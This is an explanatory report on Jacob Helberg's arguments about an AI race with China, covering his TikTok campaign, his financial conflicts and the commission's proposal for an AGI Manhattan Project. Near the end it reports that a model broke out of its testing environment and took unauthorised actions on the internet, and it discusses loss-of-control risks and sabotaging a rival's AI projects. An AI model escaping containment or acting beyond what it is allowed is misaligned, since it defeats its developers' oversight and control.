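# Jacob Helberg on AI and the US-China contest for technological supremacy

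## Who Helberg is and why he thinks AI decides the contest with China

Jacob Helberg is an American and French writer and technology adviser who has served since 16 October 2025 as US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, the State Department's senior post for economic policy. He holds that the United States and China are in a race for the lead in artificial intelligence and that the United States has to win it. He developed the outline of that view before today's AI systems existed, first at Google, where his job was to counter foreign propaganda, and then in his book *The Wires of War* (2021).

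Helberg worked at Google from 2016 to 2020. He created a "Good Neighbor Policy" there, which used software to detect news sites that misrepresented their owners or country of origin, according to the Daily Herald's May 2024 profile, *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules*. Many colleagues thought technology would make authoritarian countries freer, and Google was reportedly considering a censored product for the Chinese market. Helberg was more pessimistic. After Google he held posts at Stanford University and several Washington think tanks, and from 2023 to 2024 he sat on the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (the China commission), a bipartisan body that advises Congress. He also advised Alex Karp, chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, from 2023 to 2025. He co-founded the Hill and Valley Forum, a network of technology investors,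 founders and members of Congress. He had once raised funds for Democrats, but he gave about $2 million towards Donald Trump's 2024 campaign. The Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a hostile but detailed profile, found no published research from his think-tank posts. This report therefore pieces together his argument about AI from his book, testimony, interviews and speeches, most of which were meant to persuade.

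### The Wires of War

In *The Wires of War*, Helberg argues that intertwined economies deter the great powers from open war, which would damage all of them, so they fight in the zone between war and peace. He calls this the "Gray War", a struggle between democracies led by the United States and autocracies led by China.

Its weapons are ordinary commercial products. To explain why, Helberg borrows the international relations theorist Hans Morgenthau's point that a state armed only with large nuclear weapons can threaten total destruction and do little else. AI, 5G mobile networks and drones are less destructive and so easier to use, an inverse relation Helberg calls the "usability-destructiveness paradox". An attack through them can do serious harm while the victim struggles to prove who was behind it, which lowers the risk of retaliation.

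The publisher, Simon & Schuster, describes a war on two fronts. At the front end, governments fight over software and what people see on their screens. Russia was the first opponent there, and China and Iran joined later. Helberg describes two methods. In "firehosing", a government publishes so much material on a topic that it buries everything else. In "information laundering", it plants a story and artificially amplifies it until it reaches mainstream forums. The back end is the internet's hardware (phones, satellites, fibre-optic cables, 5G equipment), where the opponent is mostly China. Helberg's example is a 2010 risk assessment, commissioned by the Dutch telecoms company KPN, that found the Chinese supplier Huawei could access everything on KPN's network, including political leaders' conversations. The finding does not establish that Huawei listened in.

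Reviewers largely accepted Helberg's diagnosis. Datta (2022), writing *The 'Gray War' combat zone* two weeks into Russia's full invasion of Ukraine, thought the predictions looked prescient. He pointed to the cyberattacks that crippled communications and power grids in Georgia and Ukraine before Russian forces moved. The methods are real, but "war" is a looser description, since it has to cover an attack on a power grid, a rumour in a news feed and a subsidised phone company winning contracts.

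Helberg's statements about trade are also in tension. In the book, he says economic interdependence keeps the great powers from open war. By January 2026, when he was in office, he was calling it naive to have assumed that economic integration would bring geopolitical stability. Both can be true if trade deters war but not blackmail. In that case, though, loosening trade ties might also make war more likely.

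AI has a fairly small part in Helberg's book *The Wires of War*. It appears in a list with 5G and drones, and Publishers Weekly's review mentions that it could make propaganda more disruptive and harder to spot. The wires of the title matter most. AI became central to Helberg's case later.

### The argument in four premises

1. Technological rivalry with China is a form of war. Helberg made this claim as an author in October 2021, with the "Gray War". He kept the comparison as a campaigner: in May 2024, answering the charge that technology firms stood to profit from his proposals, he told his interviewers that companies had also benefited from making weapons in World War II.

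2. AI is the technology that matters most in that rivalry. Helberg (2025), in *Statement of Jacob S. Helberg*, his testimony of 10 June 2025 as a nominee, told senators that countries harnessing AI were "economically leaping ahead of others". On 29 January 2026, by then in office, he called the AI race "a fundamental struggle for the architecture of the 21st century" at an event recorded in Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026).

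3. The country that exploits a new technology first shifts the balance of power. On 19 November 2024, as a member of the China commission, he told the Reuters reporters Martina and Tong (2024) that countries "first to exploit periods of rapid technological change" can often cause such shifts.

4. A lead for the Chinese Communist Party would threaten America's survival or freedom. The nearest he has come to saying so is his testimony of 24 February 2026 to the House Foreign Affairs Committee: "I came here to speak to you about survival."

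Helberg makes these claims more strongly on some occasions than on others. To Reuters he said "can often", and in his Senate statement seven months later he said rapid technological change "can lead to" major shifts in power, without mentioning who gets there first. In his February 2026 testimony he said without hedging that the nation that controls AI's industrial foundation "will lead the century", according to Legis1's *State Department's Helberg Pitches "Pax Silica" to House Foreign Affairs Panel*. His language of war, however, has softened since he took office. At the Hudson Institute he described his supply-chain work as "actually not a China strategy, it's an America strategy", though in the same appearance he accused unnamed opponents of weaponising supply chains.

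New India Abroad's *U.S. pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot* quotes what Helberg said after he spoke of "survival". The question for him was who would control the industrial foundations of AI and "who will be forced to depend on those who do", and he added that "dependency is vulnerability". So the danger he described to Congress was subordination, in which a country that cannot get chips or minerals without a rival's consent has to do what the rival wants. His book makes the same argument about sovereignty, but applies it to telephone networks instead of the AI supply chain. The claim is serious but much narrower than the destruction of the United States, and the quoted passage is about dependence in general and does not name the Chinese Communist Party.

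Helberg does not use the word "existential" in any of these statements. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told the Daily Herald in 2024 that Helberg's circle was warning of an "existential risk to all of humanity" when what it wanted was government money. Calo's phrase referred to danger from AI itself. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* uses "existential threat" to sum up what Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, and other technology leaders had said about China and American democracy. Helberg's position is close to theirs.

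### Is AI the technology that matters most?

The case for this premise has become stronger since 2021, and part of the evidence comes from Helberg's own government. In early June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models made by the American developer Anthropic, and restored access three weeks later. Helberg defended the order in an interview with the South China Morning Post (Seth, 2026, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep*), saying the administration did not want cyberattacks on critical infrastructure at home or in allied countries. The government withheld a commercial product from foreigners because it feared sabotage, which fits the book's theory of usable weapons well.

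His economic evidence is weaker. In the Senate statement, Helberg refers to a new "Great Divergence", the historians' term for the gap in wealth that opened between western Europe and the rest of the world with industrialisation. In February 2026 he said that the countries in Pax Silica, the AI supply-chain coalition he leads, were growing by 4.7 percent on average, against 1.5 percent for the G7. This comparison is very little evidence of AI's effect on growth, because the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom belong to both groups, and the coalition had just taken in India, which was growing fast long before chatbots were in use there.

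A different objection is that AI depends on too many other things to be decisive by itself. Bauschard (2026) raises it in *The Race to What?* in response to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had warned that a Chinese lead in AI would allow China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard argues that drones also require minerals, factories, energy, engineers, logistics and trained units, none of which a country gains by building models that score higher on benchmarks.

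This argument has less force against Helberg. He wrote in 2021 that "de-industrialization is disarmament", and he told Congress in 2026 that control of AI's *industrial foundation* decides who leads. He can accept nearly everything on Bauschard's list, but doing so changes the premise that AI decides the contest. If mines, chip plants and power stations decide it, AI is the reason they have become so valuable, and a country could have the best model and still lose.

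### First to invent or first to spread

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has studied the history that Helberg appeals to and draws a different conclusion about the value of being first. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that a country pulls ahead by spreading general-purpose technologies most widely, whereas the familiar explanation is that it dominates a few new industries early and collects the profits while rivals catch up. General-purpose technologies, such as electricity, have uses in almost every trade. They raise a country's productivity only after they have spread through the whole economy, which takes decades because factories have to be rebuilt and workers retrained. American factories could buy electric power in the 1880s but got most of the productivity gain in the 1920s. Ding thinks the spread of a technology depends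 above all on how many ordinary engineers a country trains and how well it connects them with firms.

He tests this on three industrial revolutions. During the first, France's scientists were at least as distinguished as Britain's, but Britain had the advantage of a large supply of mechanics who could use iron machinery in many trades. In the second, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States, which had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its manufacturing, overtook Britain as the leading economy. The third is the hardest to reconcile with forecasts based on a lead in a single industry. In the 1980s Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to become the leading economy. It never did, which Ding attributes to the United States using computers across more of its economy.

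Three cases is a small sample, and historians dispute each one. But Helberg's argument depends on them too, since he introduces the point in his Senate statement with "history teaches us."

How far Helberg and Ding disagree depends on what Helberg means by "exploit". If he means being first to put a technology to use everywhere, Ding would agree with most of the premise. If he means being first to build the most advanced version, Ding's account of history counts against it. Helberg has given support to both readings. His remark to Reuters fits the second, because it accompanied the commission's proposal for a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental task. But in January 2026, at the Hudson Institute, he included wide use among three fronts on which the United States has to win: innovation, "market share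 and diffusion", and secure supply chains.

The second of those fronts looks like only a partial concession to Ding. Helberg explained that diffusion "is really market share", meaning that American systems become the default around the world. Ding mostly means adoption at home, by hospitals, machine shops and small firms. A country could sell AI to half the world and still be slow to use it itself. The "pro-adoption" policy that Helberg described to Congress a month later is closer to Ding's idea, though the phrase referred to regulation and did not cover training engineers.

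Helberg could reply with his own argument about Huawei: whoever installs a country's network first is hard to remove and keeps access for years. An early lead in distribution can therefore last even after the technology falls behind. This probably holds for data centres and telecoms equipment. It is more doubtful for AI models, because a customer can usually change software more easily than a country can replace its mobile network.

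### How much of a lead, and for how long

The three fronts also partly answer critics' complaint that nobody in the debate says what winning means. *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, an article on the site of the research firm Rhodium Group, finds that neither governments nor companies have a clear idea of what winning would mean. Carchidi and Soliman (2024), in *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race to AI*, made the same criticism of American strategy, arguing that it lacked an explicit conception of AI supremacy.

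The goal of winning the race is too vague to help anyone choose between selling advanced chips abroad and holding them back, because people cite it as a reason for both. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* notes that in May 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, cited the need to win the race as a reason to sell advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Others cite the same need as a reason to hold chips back.

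Helberg at least says what the race is in, but he gives no amounts. Bauschard asks whether any supposed lead works outside a benchmark, can beat the other side's countermeasures, can be deployed at scale, and will outlast the next model release. An American company might have the best model in September and a Chinese one in October. A lead of a few weeks might be enough to matter if, say, one side could break into the other's weapons and power grid and the other could neither detect the attack nor recover from it. It would matter much less for the slow economic divergence that Helberg described to the Senate.

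A reason to think that small leads in AI grow would rescue the premise about being first. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave one in January 2026. He said in the committee's *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing on Winning the AI Arms* (2026) that AI helps to improve other AI, so in this race "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead". If that is right, Ding's cases may be poor guides, because steam engines could not design better steam engines. Mast's argument would also support Helberg's case, and it is probably the best answer to Ding that either of them has.

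The argument also assumes that the country making the gains can keep them from its rival, and can turn them into economic or military strength faster than the rival can copy or counter them. Researchers at Wichita State University (2025), advising the government on its AI plans, called winner-take-all arguments about AI "tenuous" and noted that AGI has no agreed definition. A very large lead may also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent.

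## Why he wants Silicon Valley and the national-security agencies to work together

Private companies build America's AI, so the government depends on them to lead in it. Helberg thinks Washington and Silicon Valley have grown dangerously far apart, and that their distrust of each other weakens the United States. He also thinks technology companies cannot stay neutral between America and China, and that private firms should supply the state's technological strength. As a nominee, he told senators that relations between Washington and Silicon Valley would "directly shape the strength of America's military and the size of its economy".

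### What he asks for

In practice he wants three separate things. The first is for founders and lawmakers to know each other personally. According to his biography at the Milken Institute, a think tank, the Hill and Valley Forum has bridged a "knowledge gap" between Silicon Valley and Capitol Hill. It is hard to object to legislators understanding AI before they regulate it.

He also wants government money to go to technology companies. In May 2024, people familiar with his group's plans said it would press for AI grants and contracts, which could benefit many of its own members, according to a story carried by the Daily Herald. In office, he has described the Pax Silica fund as a way to use public money to attract private money, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*.

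Helberg also wants companies to take America's side. Daniel (2023), in *There's a 'tech war' brewing between the U.S. and China*, reported that he had warned the "tech war" would split the world into two camps. By May 2024 he was saying that "the era of neutrality" had ended.

A company can do any one of these without the others. For example, a start-up can turn away Chinese investors and never bid for a Pentagon contract. So a good argument that companies should refuse to help Beijing is not enough to establish that Washington should pay them.

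Helberg's public statements give little evidence of how much harm the rift has done, and China's example complicates his argument. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) notes that after Jack Ma, the head of Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in 2020, Beijing blocked his company's $37 billion share offering and began a crackdown that wiped $2 trillion off the industry's value. In July 2026 a Chinese start-up, Moonshot AI, nonetheless released a model that beat American competitors on some benchmarks. A country can evidently produce strong AI even when its government and technology companies are on bad terms. Helberg could answer that Washington mostly has to persuade companies to cooperate, whereas Beijing can order them to.

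Taking sides probably also hurts American companies abroad. Helberg complains that Chinese companies cannot refuse their government. The more openly American companies present themselves as part of American strategy, the more easily foreign customers can make the same complaint about them, and Helberg wants those customers to adopt American AI as their default.

### From a private dinner to a policy launch

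Accounts differ on whether the forum's first dinner was in 2022 or March 2023 because there were two dinners. In 2022, Helberg brought about 100 venture capitalists and lawmakers together on Washington's Embassy Row so that legislators could get to know the few Silicon Valley companies that wanted to sell defence technology to the government. The forum itself began in March 2023, when Helberg and two venture capitalists, Delian Asparouhov and Christian Garrett, held a dinner shortly before TikTok's chief executive testified to Congress. The Revolving Door Project also distinguishes the two dates. Newcomer's *In Washington, Silicon Valley's Iconoclasts Cheer an America-First Consensus* counts four years of events by 2025, which fits a start in 2022.

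The forum has no formal power. It works by bringing people together, at first privately, and the early dinners became a back channel between investors and like-minded members of Congress. Founders Fund, Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, sponsored the dinner, and Palantir sponsors the annual event. So companies that sell to the government, or invest in those that do, help pay for events where they meet the people who write its budgets.

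The first public event, in May 2024, sold out. The speakers included the Senate's Democratic majority leader, Chuck Schumer, and the Republican senator John Thune. One session was about how ready America was for "an AI Pearl Harbor", and the day ended with a video message from Donald Trump.

*Welcome to the China Hawk Industrial Complex* (Black, 2025) describes the forum a year later, when it filled a 450-seat theatre in the Capitol Visitor Center and had more than 40 panellists, ten of them members of Congress. By then its original aim of linking the defence and technology industries had narrowed to countering China. Helberg opened the event by saying, "We've made the 2021 counter-culture the 2025 mainstream culture." Leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic voiced support for much of the programme. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, took a dig during his panel at Benchmark, an American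 venture firm that had reportedly backed the Chinese AI start-up Manus. Michael cited no rule against the investment. He used embarrassment to apply pressure, and his department is one of the customers that Silicon Valley's defence companies most want.

On 23 July 2025 the forum and the *All-In* podcast hosted the event at which the Trump administration presented its AI Action Plan, a 28-page document with more than 90 recommendations, including looser regulation, more data centres and more exports of American technology to approved countries. Goldman (2025) reported in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* that Helberg was on stage, six weeks after his Senate hearing and still awaiting confirmation. Two White House advisers, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, had produced the plan. Sacks was also a venture capitalist and a host of the podcast, so by then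 some of the people Helberg had wanted to introduce to the government were helping to run it.

### The campaign against TikTok

The forum's first big cause was TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance and used by about 170 million Americans. Helberg argued that the government should treat it as a tool of the Chinese Communist Party. At a hearing of the China commission in February 2024, he called it "likely the most extensive intelligence operation" by any foreign power against the United States, according to The Intercept's *Tech Official Pushing TikTok Ban Could Reap Windfall From U.S.–China Cold War* (2024). That April, he and the investor Vinod Khosla signed a full-page advertisement in the *New York Times* that called the app a "weapon of war".

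He relied mostly on persistence. For more than a year he accepted every speaking engagement and television slot, hosted lawmakers at his home in Miami and flew to Washington three times a week. He said he had spoken to over 100 members of Congress.

He also needed Silicon Valley not to fight back. When the first Trump administration tried to ban TikTok in 2020, the app's American investors, including leaders of the venture firm Sequoia Capital, went to Washington to protect it. In May 2024 Sequoia's new leader spoke at Helberg's forum, which Helberg called "a complete sea change". Patriotism may not fully explain the change, since by then TikTok was a major competitor of some American technology companies.

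The journalist David Remnick pressed Helberg for evidence in WNYC Studios' *How a Tech Executive Lobbied Lawmakers for the TikTok Ban*. Helberg first cited a 2017 Chinese law that obliges organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and keep their help secret. He said one could "easily imagine" ByteDance staff in China complying without telling TikTok's American offices. When Remnick asked whether the country should act on imagined scenarios, Helberg replied that the United States already restricts foreign ownership of traditional media without waiting for proof of harm.

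His most concrete example was Evan Turner, a former TikTok employee. TikTok's chief executive had testified that American users' data was stored on servers in the United States and overseen by American staff, but Turner said he had sent ByteDance workers in Beijing spreadsheets with the names, email addresses, IP addresses and locations of hundreds of thousands of American users. Helberg also cited statistical research by the Network Contagion Research Institute, a think tank, which found that what TikTok promotes and suppresses matches Chinese censorship and propaganda rules. The Justice Department had given members of Congress further evidence in classified briefings. ByteDance has repeatedly denied that it does the Chinese government's bidding.

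If Turner's account is right, TikTok's assurances were unreliable and the data had reached people whom Chinese law could compel to hand it over. That does not show that Chinese intelligence had the data. The missing proof may matter little for a law that forces a sale, because the media-ownership rules Helberg mentioned also guard against what an owner could do. But it matters a good deal for his claim to the commission that TikTok was an intelligence operation of record size. That claim means the spying was already happening, which his public evidence does not show.

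The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act required ByteDance to sell TikTok's American operations or have app stores drop TikTok. About 80 percent of the House voted for the bill, and President Biden signed it in April 2024. The Daily Herald credits Helberg's group with helping to draft and promote it. It is impossible to say how many votes he changed, because the Justice Department was privately making its own case to the same members. Helberg predicted that a court challenge would fail, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

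The campaign used personal ties to turn a demand for allegiance into law, without needing government contracts. Money became a larger part of the programme once the group turned to AI, around the time its associates were drafting an order to undo Biden's AI rules.

### Who stands to gain

Ryan Calo, the law professor who accused Helberg's circle of wanting government money, had the same objection to the TikTok law. He thought the group had got a whole platform banned "on the speculation of self-interested tech millionaires". "Doomsday-ing is good marketing," he said, but he thought it distracted from less dramatic needs such as proper funding for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government laboratory that evaluates AI.

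Much of the criticism concerns Palantir, which sells data-analysis and AI software to the armed forces. Helberg became senior adviser to its chief executive in August 2023, while he sat on the China commission. Bill Hartung, who studies the defence industry at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, told The Intercept that holding both roles was "a clear conflict-of-interest". Other experts saw no legal barrier to it. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, wanted Helberg to make clear whether he was speaking for Palantir's chief executive or as an adviser to Congress. Helberg's commission biography began with the Palantir job, but nobody mentioned the company at the February 2024 hearing.

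Helberg told Remnick that Palantir had no part in the TikTok campaign and nothing to gain from it, and that he had been working on the issue since 2020. The dates support him, since he had published a book of these views before Palantir hired him. He is probably also right that a forced sale of TikTok does not directly benefit Palantir. His critics mostly allege that Palantir benefits more broadly, because the more Washington fears China, the more it spends on military software. Palantir's chief operating officer told investors in 2023 that the company had China in mind as it expanded in the western Pacific.

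The same hostility hurts other American companies. Some chip makers lobbied hard against limits on their sales to China, and Helberg told Remnick that Beijing might retaliate against Apple or Tesla. His position therefore favours firms that sell to the Pentagon or compete with Chinese companies, rather than the technology industry as a whole, and his household had a good deal of money invested in such firms.

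Helberg's 2025 financial disclosure valued his Palantir shares at between $100,001 and $250,000, out of reported assets of at least $112 million, according to the Revolving Door Project. He promised in his ethics agreement (U.S. Office of Government Ethics, *Ethics Undertakings*, 2025) to sell the shares within 90 days of confirmation. He and his husband, the venture capitalist Keith Rabois, also agreed to sell many other holdings, including AMD, Intel and Lockheed Martin.

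The interests the couple kept matter more. Rabois is a managing director of Khosla Ventures and a former partner at Founders Fund, and he holds equity and carried interest (a share of the profits) in their funds. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Palantir Adviser to Keep SpaceX, OpenAI Stakes in Trump Role* (2025) reported that the couple kept stakes in OpenAI, SpaceX and the weapons maker Anduril through these holdings. Khosla Ventures, which invests in OpenAI, is the firm of Vinod Khosla, who signed the TikTok advertisement with Helberg. The advertisement said neither man stood "to gain or lose anything" from the bill.

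The agreement lists nine sectors with a "heightened risk" of conflict, starting with AI software. Unless he obtains a waiver, Helberg must stay out of any particular matter that he knows would directly and predictably affect the funds or the companies they own. The rule covers decisions about a single company or an identifiable class of companies, but it seems not to cover very broad policy. He may not share non-public information with Rabois, and State Department officials screen his work. In the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Agreement Compliance Certification*, he declared that he had completed the sales, was continuing to recuse himself and had received no waivers.

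Shaw (2025), in *Tech Insider Helberg Poised to Shape U.S. Foreign Policy*, wrote that the Senate hearing passed without substantial discussion of these conflicts. Jeanne Shaheen, the committee's senior Democrat, did raise them in her opening statement (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Nominations*, 2025), asking how Helberg could counter China in AI, space and renewable energy if he had to avoid meetings about them. According to the ethics agreement, the State Department had advised that recusals would not substantially limit his work. The agreement lists the work he expected to do, including gas exports, critical minerals and sanctions, but does not list AI. Within two months of taking office, he was launching a coalition to secure the AI supply chain. None of this is evidence that he broke the rules, but the certification consists of yes-or-no answers, so an outsider cannot tell which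 decisions he has recused himself from.

### The comparison with the Second World War

Helberg calls this kind of criticism "unhealthy". He draws a comparison with the weapons makers of the Second World War and claims that the whole country benefited even more than they did.

That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks profit alone discredits a policy. A company can be paid for something the country needs, and an adviser with money at stake can still be right about China. But the comparison assumes that the United States is in something like a war, which is the point in dispute. Americans in 1942 knew that Japan had attacked without having to rely on an arms maker's adviser. Part of the evidence about TikTok was secret, so the public had to rely on people who had seen it or who campaigned on it. An advocate's financial interests matter more when outsiders cannot check the claims in this way.

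Under the wartime bargain, Washington also taxed excess profits, renegotiated contracts it thought too generous and told factories what they could make. Helberg's group, by contrast, was asking for AI contracts while it worked to remove the government's AI rules.

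## Racing to AGI and the place he gives to safety

In November 2024 the China commission sent Congress 32 recommendations, the first of which was a crash programme to build AGI. This was the most ambitious request for public money with Helberg's name on it. All 12 commissioners approved the report, so Helberg endorsed the proposal, but the wording is the commission's. He went further in his own remarks to Reuters that day, saying that China was already racing towards AGI.

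### What the commission asked for

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommends that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The first of the recommendation's two specific measures would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and funding, to hire leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually provides money one year at a time, and a company takes less risk in building a huge data centre if its contract runs for several years.

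The second would have the Secretary of Defense give a "DX rating" to items in "the artificial intelligence ecosystem". The Decoder explains that this rating designates programmes of the highest national priority. Suppliers must fill DX-rated orders before any others, so a maker of chips or electrical transformers would serve the AGI project first.

The recommendation does not specify a cost, a deadline or who would own the finished system. The Army ran the original Manhattan Project and the government owned the bombs, whereas this programme would pay private companies. The goal is also unclear, because the commission defines AGI as "as good as or better than" human capabilities but then adds that it would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is a much more demanding standard.

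The commission's proposal also doesn't say how anyone would keep such a system under control. In the forum thread *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), one reader reported searching the full report for "alignment", the field's word for making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend, and finding no use of it in that sense. Another commenter expected the contracts to become a large share of the leading laboratories' revenue, and called this "soft nationalization". The proposal was an outline, and Congress would have had to write the details, but it was specific enough to include a procurement rating.

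Helberg defended the proposal to Reuters partly with his premise about first movers. *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024) also quotes him as saying that "China is racing towards AGI" and that it was "critical that we take them extremely seriously". As an example of what a public-private partnership might do, he suggested faster permits for data centres, because energy was holding back the training of large models. That is a sensible idea, but it is much smaller than a Manhattan Project, and a government could adopt it without holding any particular view about AGI.

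### What became of it

Congress has not created the programme. The name was popular in Trump's circle before the commission used it. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024) described plans that July for a series of military technology projects with the same name.

The closest thing to it is the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. It directs the department to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data and use them to train AI models and agents for research. Private companies take part.

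Genesis falls short of what the commission asked for. Its stated goal is to speed up science with AI, not to build AGI. An executive order cannot grant the new multiyear spending authority that the commission wanted from Congress, and this one does not give the AI industry a DX rating. If anything, Genesis is closer to Jeffrey Ding's advice about spreading a technology than to a race to invent one. American companies went on pursuing AGI mostly with private money, which weakens the case that they needed a federal programme to do so.

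### Is China racing to AGI?

The commission's report does not support Helberg's claim. It runs to nearly 800 pages and mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in connection with its recommendation that America race to build it. According to its findings on AI, China is advancing quickly and wants the technology for economic growth and for military uses such as unmanned vehicles and decision-making, while the United States leads in models, advanced chips and total computing power. None of this is evidence of a Chinese crash programme for AGI. The report also makes elementary mistakes, such as referring to a non-existent "ChatGPT-3" and calling the company OpenAI a "closed model". These mistakes suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI checked the draft, though they don't refute the recommendation.

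Helberg may have known more than he could say, since the commission receives classified briefings and can put what it learns in a classified annex. But as with TikTok, the public had no evidence beyond his word.

China's published plans are mostly about industry. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core industry worth one trillion yuan. In August 2025 the council issued its "AI Plus" plan, which called for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. A government convinced that the first AGI would decide the whole contest would probably not make adoption its main target, although it might also keep an AGI programme secret.

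Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, recalls that several outside experts insisted for years that China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning that its government and laboratories did not treat AGI as near and decisive. A June 2026 Brookings podcast, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, likewise starts from the view that the two countries have taken different approaches.

The picture changed during 2026, at least for Chinese companies. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs (2026) gives both examples in *Trump on superintelligence* and has the impression that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but mostly not in superintelligence, a system far beyond any human mind.

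Helberg's claim that "China is racing" towards AGI was poorly supported when he made it, and it has since become more accurate about Chinese laboratories than about the Chinese state. He might reply that this distinction matters little, since he holds that Chinese companies cannot refuse their government. But his claim implies that the government has decided to direct laboratories towards AGI, not just that it could. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that China's leaders see AGI purely as a prize.

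### Would a race make the United States safer?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the United States should not race to build superintelligence even if China were racing. Superintelligence is close to the higher of the commission's two definitions of AGI. They start from beliefs held by supporters of a race, namely that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive.

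They derive three dangers from those assumptions. A state that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage has a strong reason to attack first, so the race makes war more likely. The race also gives both sides less time to learn how to control what they are building, and losing control of a system strong enough to defeat a great power would be terrible. Finally, whoever commands such a system could use it at home against the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

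Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents the two countries with a *trust dilemma*. If racing is likely to end in war or loss of control, each country would prefer that both hold back, and races only because it fears that the other will race. Better verification could then change what both of them do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so promises of restraint are worthless, and verification would help only if somebody could also punish cheating.

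Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends heavily on how likely loss of control is, as well as on the military premise. An official who thinks that loss of control is very unlikely and that the winner takes everything still faces the prisoner's dilemma.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes a more hard-headed objection. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, a technology leader, had himself warned Washington about China's AI. They want the United States to compete hard with China, in chip manufacturing for example, but they oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they expect rivals to stop it. The project would need enormous data centres, which are easy to see. A rival that feared permanent subordination could spy on it, sabotage its training runs by cyberattack and, as a last resort, bomb the buildings.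 They expect this to produce a stand-off they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and they want governments to stabilise it rather than test it.

Their theory has some weak points. Sabotage deters only if rivals can tell how close a project is to success, and advances in algorithms are much harder to see than buildings. Developers can also restart a hacked training run. And China would have to believe that superintelligence was near enough to justify attacking a nuclear power. If Chinese leaders don't believe that, the deterrent is weak, but so is the case that they are racing.

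Supporters of a race answer both papers with an argument Thompson says he often hears, that America cannot slow down unless China does, and China won't. David Sacks added numbers to this argument in June 2026, when he estimated the American lead at six to nine months and said "every month counts" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

I find a different version of the reply more persuasive on its merits—

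a country that is ahead can stop to fix a dangerous system, and one that is level cannot. That gives even a cautious government a reason to want a lead. It works only if somebody is willing to spend the lead on caution, which is hard to square with the idea that every month counts. It has happened at least once. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one broke out of its testing environment and took unauthorised actions on the internet, according to Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*.

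### Regulation as red tape

In 2024, Helberg held that existing laws already governed AI adequately and that "a morass of red tape" would hurt the United States in its competition with China. Forbes (2024) reported these views in a profile and called his approach a "free-for-all AI policy". He backed Trump's plan to repeal Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which put him at odds with some of the Silicon Valley leaders who had supported him over TikTok.

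The Revolving Door Project notes that Helberg and his associates drafted an order to undo Biden's executive order on AI, and that Trump rescinded Biden's order on returning to the White House. The draft's influence is unclear, since the Republican platform had already promised the repeal in July 2024. In an essay for *The Republic*, a journal published by Palantir's foundation, Helberg argued that federal law should override state AI laws. He criticised California's SB 1047, a bill that would have made large developers test their models for safety. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

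His complaint about state laws has some merit. According to CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, states considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and enacted over 100. Complying with dozens of different rules costs money, especially for a small company. But many of those bills dealt with issues like deepfakes and children's safety, which have little to do with how fast a laboratory can train its next model. Congress also rejected a moratorium on state AI laws, removing it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1, and a later attempt to put similar language in a defence bill failed.

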